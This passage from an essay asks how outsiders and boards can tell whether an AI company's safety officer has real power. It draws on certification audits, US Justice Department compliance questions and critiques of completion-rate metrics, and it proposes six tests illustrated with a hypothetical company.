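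The auditor reads the documents, then interviews people and looks at a sample of records. At Northmere she might pick one past release and ask for the test report, the advisory group's recommendation and the signed decision. She might also learn in an interview that the product manager has never heard of the safety officer, which she could not have learned from the website.

But she is checking a process. Northmere could record the advisory group's objection correctly, release the model anyway and still pass, if its own rules allowed that. It also chooses which part of its work the certificate covers. A certificate limited to products on sale would not have covered OpenAI's tests in July, because the agents in those tests were running inside the company. The standard lists 38 controls, and a company can leave some out if it explains why.

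Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had issued it this certificate. The certificate is reasonable evidence that Anthropic documents its responsibilities and checks them regularly. It can't show whether the Responsible Scaling Officer would win an argument with the chief executive. Anthropic also chose and paid its auditor, like any company seeking certification.

### What a prosecutor would ask

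US Department of Justice prosecutors ask more practical questions when they investigate a company for a crime such as bribery. They consider whether the company made a serious effort to prevent the crime, which can affect whether they bring charges, how large a penalty they seek and whether the company has to accept an outside monitor. Under the September 2024 version of the department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, they ask whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and power, and works in practice.

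Prosecutors judging the design look at whether the company understood its own risks. At Northmere they would probably ask why no rule covered tools that the product team attached after the tests. Under the 2024 version, they also consider how companies control the AI they use and who is accountable for it.

The questions about power are the most useful for judging a safety post. Prosecutors may ask how the compliance staff compare with other departments in seniority and pay, whether managers refused their requests for resources, and on what grounds. They may also ask how often these staff meet directors, whether senior managers sit in, and for examples of deals that the company stopped or changed because compliance staff had concerns. At Northmere, a history of delayed launches would be better evidence of a safety post's power than a job title, because it would be harder to invent.

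To see whether the programme works in practice, prosecutors ask how the company found the problem, what caused it and whether the company had missed earlier warnings. For OpenAI, the question about warnings would cover the observations in May and the alarm in June. The department accepts that misconduct can happen despite a good programme, so a disaster alone wouldn't show that the programme was bad.

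Relying on prosecutors has limits. They act after the harm, and releasing a dangerous model may not be a crime. Lawyers who are good at tracing bribes may not know how to interpret two successful attacks out of ten. But a board, an auditor or an evaluator working inside the company can ask the same questions without waiting for a prosecutor.

### What a completion rate leaves out

When a company has to prove that its compliance programme works, attendance at training is usually the easiest figure to find. In *Why Compliance Programs Fail and How to Fix Them* (2018), Hui Chen and Eugene Soltes argue that many companies treat compliance as a box-ticking exercise and measure whatever is convenient. Chen had advised the Justice Department on compliance and helped to write the first version of its questions, and Soltes studies corporate misconduct at Harvard Business School. A completion rate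 shows that people finished a course, but not whether the course was any good, whether they understood it or whether they now behave differently.

If 291 of Northmere's 300 employees finish the course, the company can report 97% completion. The other nine might include the head of product and the engineers who attach new tools, because they were busy with the launch. Even if everyone finished, they might have answered email while the videos played. Recently finishing the yearly security course made no clear difference to whether employees at UC San Diego Health clicked on fake phishing emails.

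Chen and Soltes want companies to decide what a programme is meant to achieve and then measure that. Northmere's course, for example, might aim to help product teams notice untested tools, so the useful figure is how many they notice. Similarly, counting a safety officer's meetings, reports and approved forms shows that she is busy, but the board needs to know whether the company acts differently because of her.

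### Six tests of a safety post

Suppose Northmere and a competitor have each published the same page about a chief safety officer who oversees releases and has direct access to the board. Anyone who read only that page would give both companies the same score. The following tests, most of them based on the Justice Department's questions, could distinguish the two roles.

| Test | What to ask | What outsiders can see at AI companies now |
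|---|---|---|
| Budget | Did she get the money, staff and computing power she asked for? | Occasional promises, but not what safety teams received |
| Access to information | How soon does she hear about a danger that a colleague has noticed? | Formal rules at some companies, and real dates after a few incidents |
| Reporting line | Who appoints her, sets her pay and can dismiss her? | Partial answers at Anthropic and OpenAI |
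| Decisions changed | Which releases did she delay or alter, and what did that cost? | A few cases, usually without the name of the person who insisted |
| Overrides recorded | When did executives reject her advice, and whom did they tell? | No regular figures |
| Time to fix known faults | How long do serious faults stay open? | Only what companies reveal about particular incidents |

Northmere could double its reported safety spending by counting the people who stop its chatbot from swearing, without paying for the monitor. A list of what the officer requested and what she received would be harder to manipulate. If she asked for ten engineers and got four, directors can ask why. She might learn to request only four, so they should also compare her resources with those of the team preparing the launch. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power would have been easier to judge if the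 company had published how much it delivered each quarter.

A director could test the officer's access to information by taking the last few safety problems and recording when anyone in the company first noticed each one and when the officer found out. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack allows a rough version of this test. About five weeks after one team noticed the message board, the leaders dealing with the July crash still hadn't heard of it. A company could shorten the recorded delay by copying the officer into every alert, possibly thousands a day, so the director should also ask what she did once she knew.

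A reporting line is easy to publish and easy to fake. An organisation chart may show a line from the safety officer to the board when she sees the directors for only ten minutes a quarter, with the chief executive in the room. It matters more whether she meets them alone and whether her bonus depends on launching on time. Outsiders don't know even the formal reporting line of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. An assessor inside a company could also ask five people from different teams who can stop the next release. If they give three different answers, the chart doesn't describe how the company works.

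Counting the decisions an officer changed can be misleading, because some changes cause much more delay than others. Suppose Northmere's chief executive accepts fifteen of the officer's requests to reword a warning to users, each of which delays a release by a day, and rejects her one request for a two-month delay. He has accepted 94% of her requests (15 out of 16), but only 20% of the delay she asked for (15 days out of 75). The second figure is a much better measure of her influence. An officer who never objects is harder to assess, but an outside expert could read the test results for releases she approved without comment and say whether they would have objected.

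Some overrides are healthy, since advisers can be too cautious, and a company that reports none may be settling disagreements informally. The record is most useful if the officer writes down her recommendation before she knows what the chief executive wants, he signs his reasons for rejecting it, and the directors receive both before the release. Northmere could undermine the record by asking for an informal preview and persuading her to soften her advice, and fear of lawsuits would give it a reason to do so. The decision records required by the EU's code of practice could help the AI Office notice this, but the public can't request them.

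Averages can hide the most serious faults. Suppose Northmere has found 20 faults this year. It fixed 18 minor ones in five days each, but two serious ones have been open for 200 days. The average is five days if it counts only the fixed faults and about 25 days if it includes the open ones, and neither figure shows how long the serious ones have been open. The board should ask for the age of the oldest serious fault. It should also ask how many faults have come back after the company marked them as fixed, since BP's auditors kept finding some of the same ones. A manager could still improve the figures by reclassifying a serious fault as minor, so someone who doesn't work for that manager should decide how serious it is.

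Internal auditors or evaluators based in the company could collect all of this. Northmere could publish most of the figures each year without revealing how to misuse its models, though the White House accord doesn't require it to. But a developer that releases three or four major models a year may have only one serious dispute, and a percentage based on one dispute means very little. Directors would learn more from reading the whole file on that dispute, starting with what the officer asked for and when.
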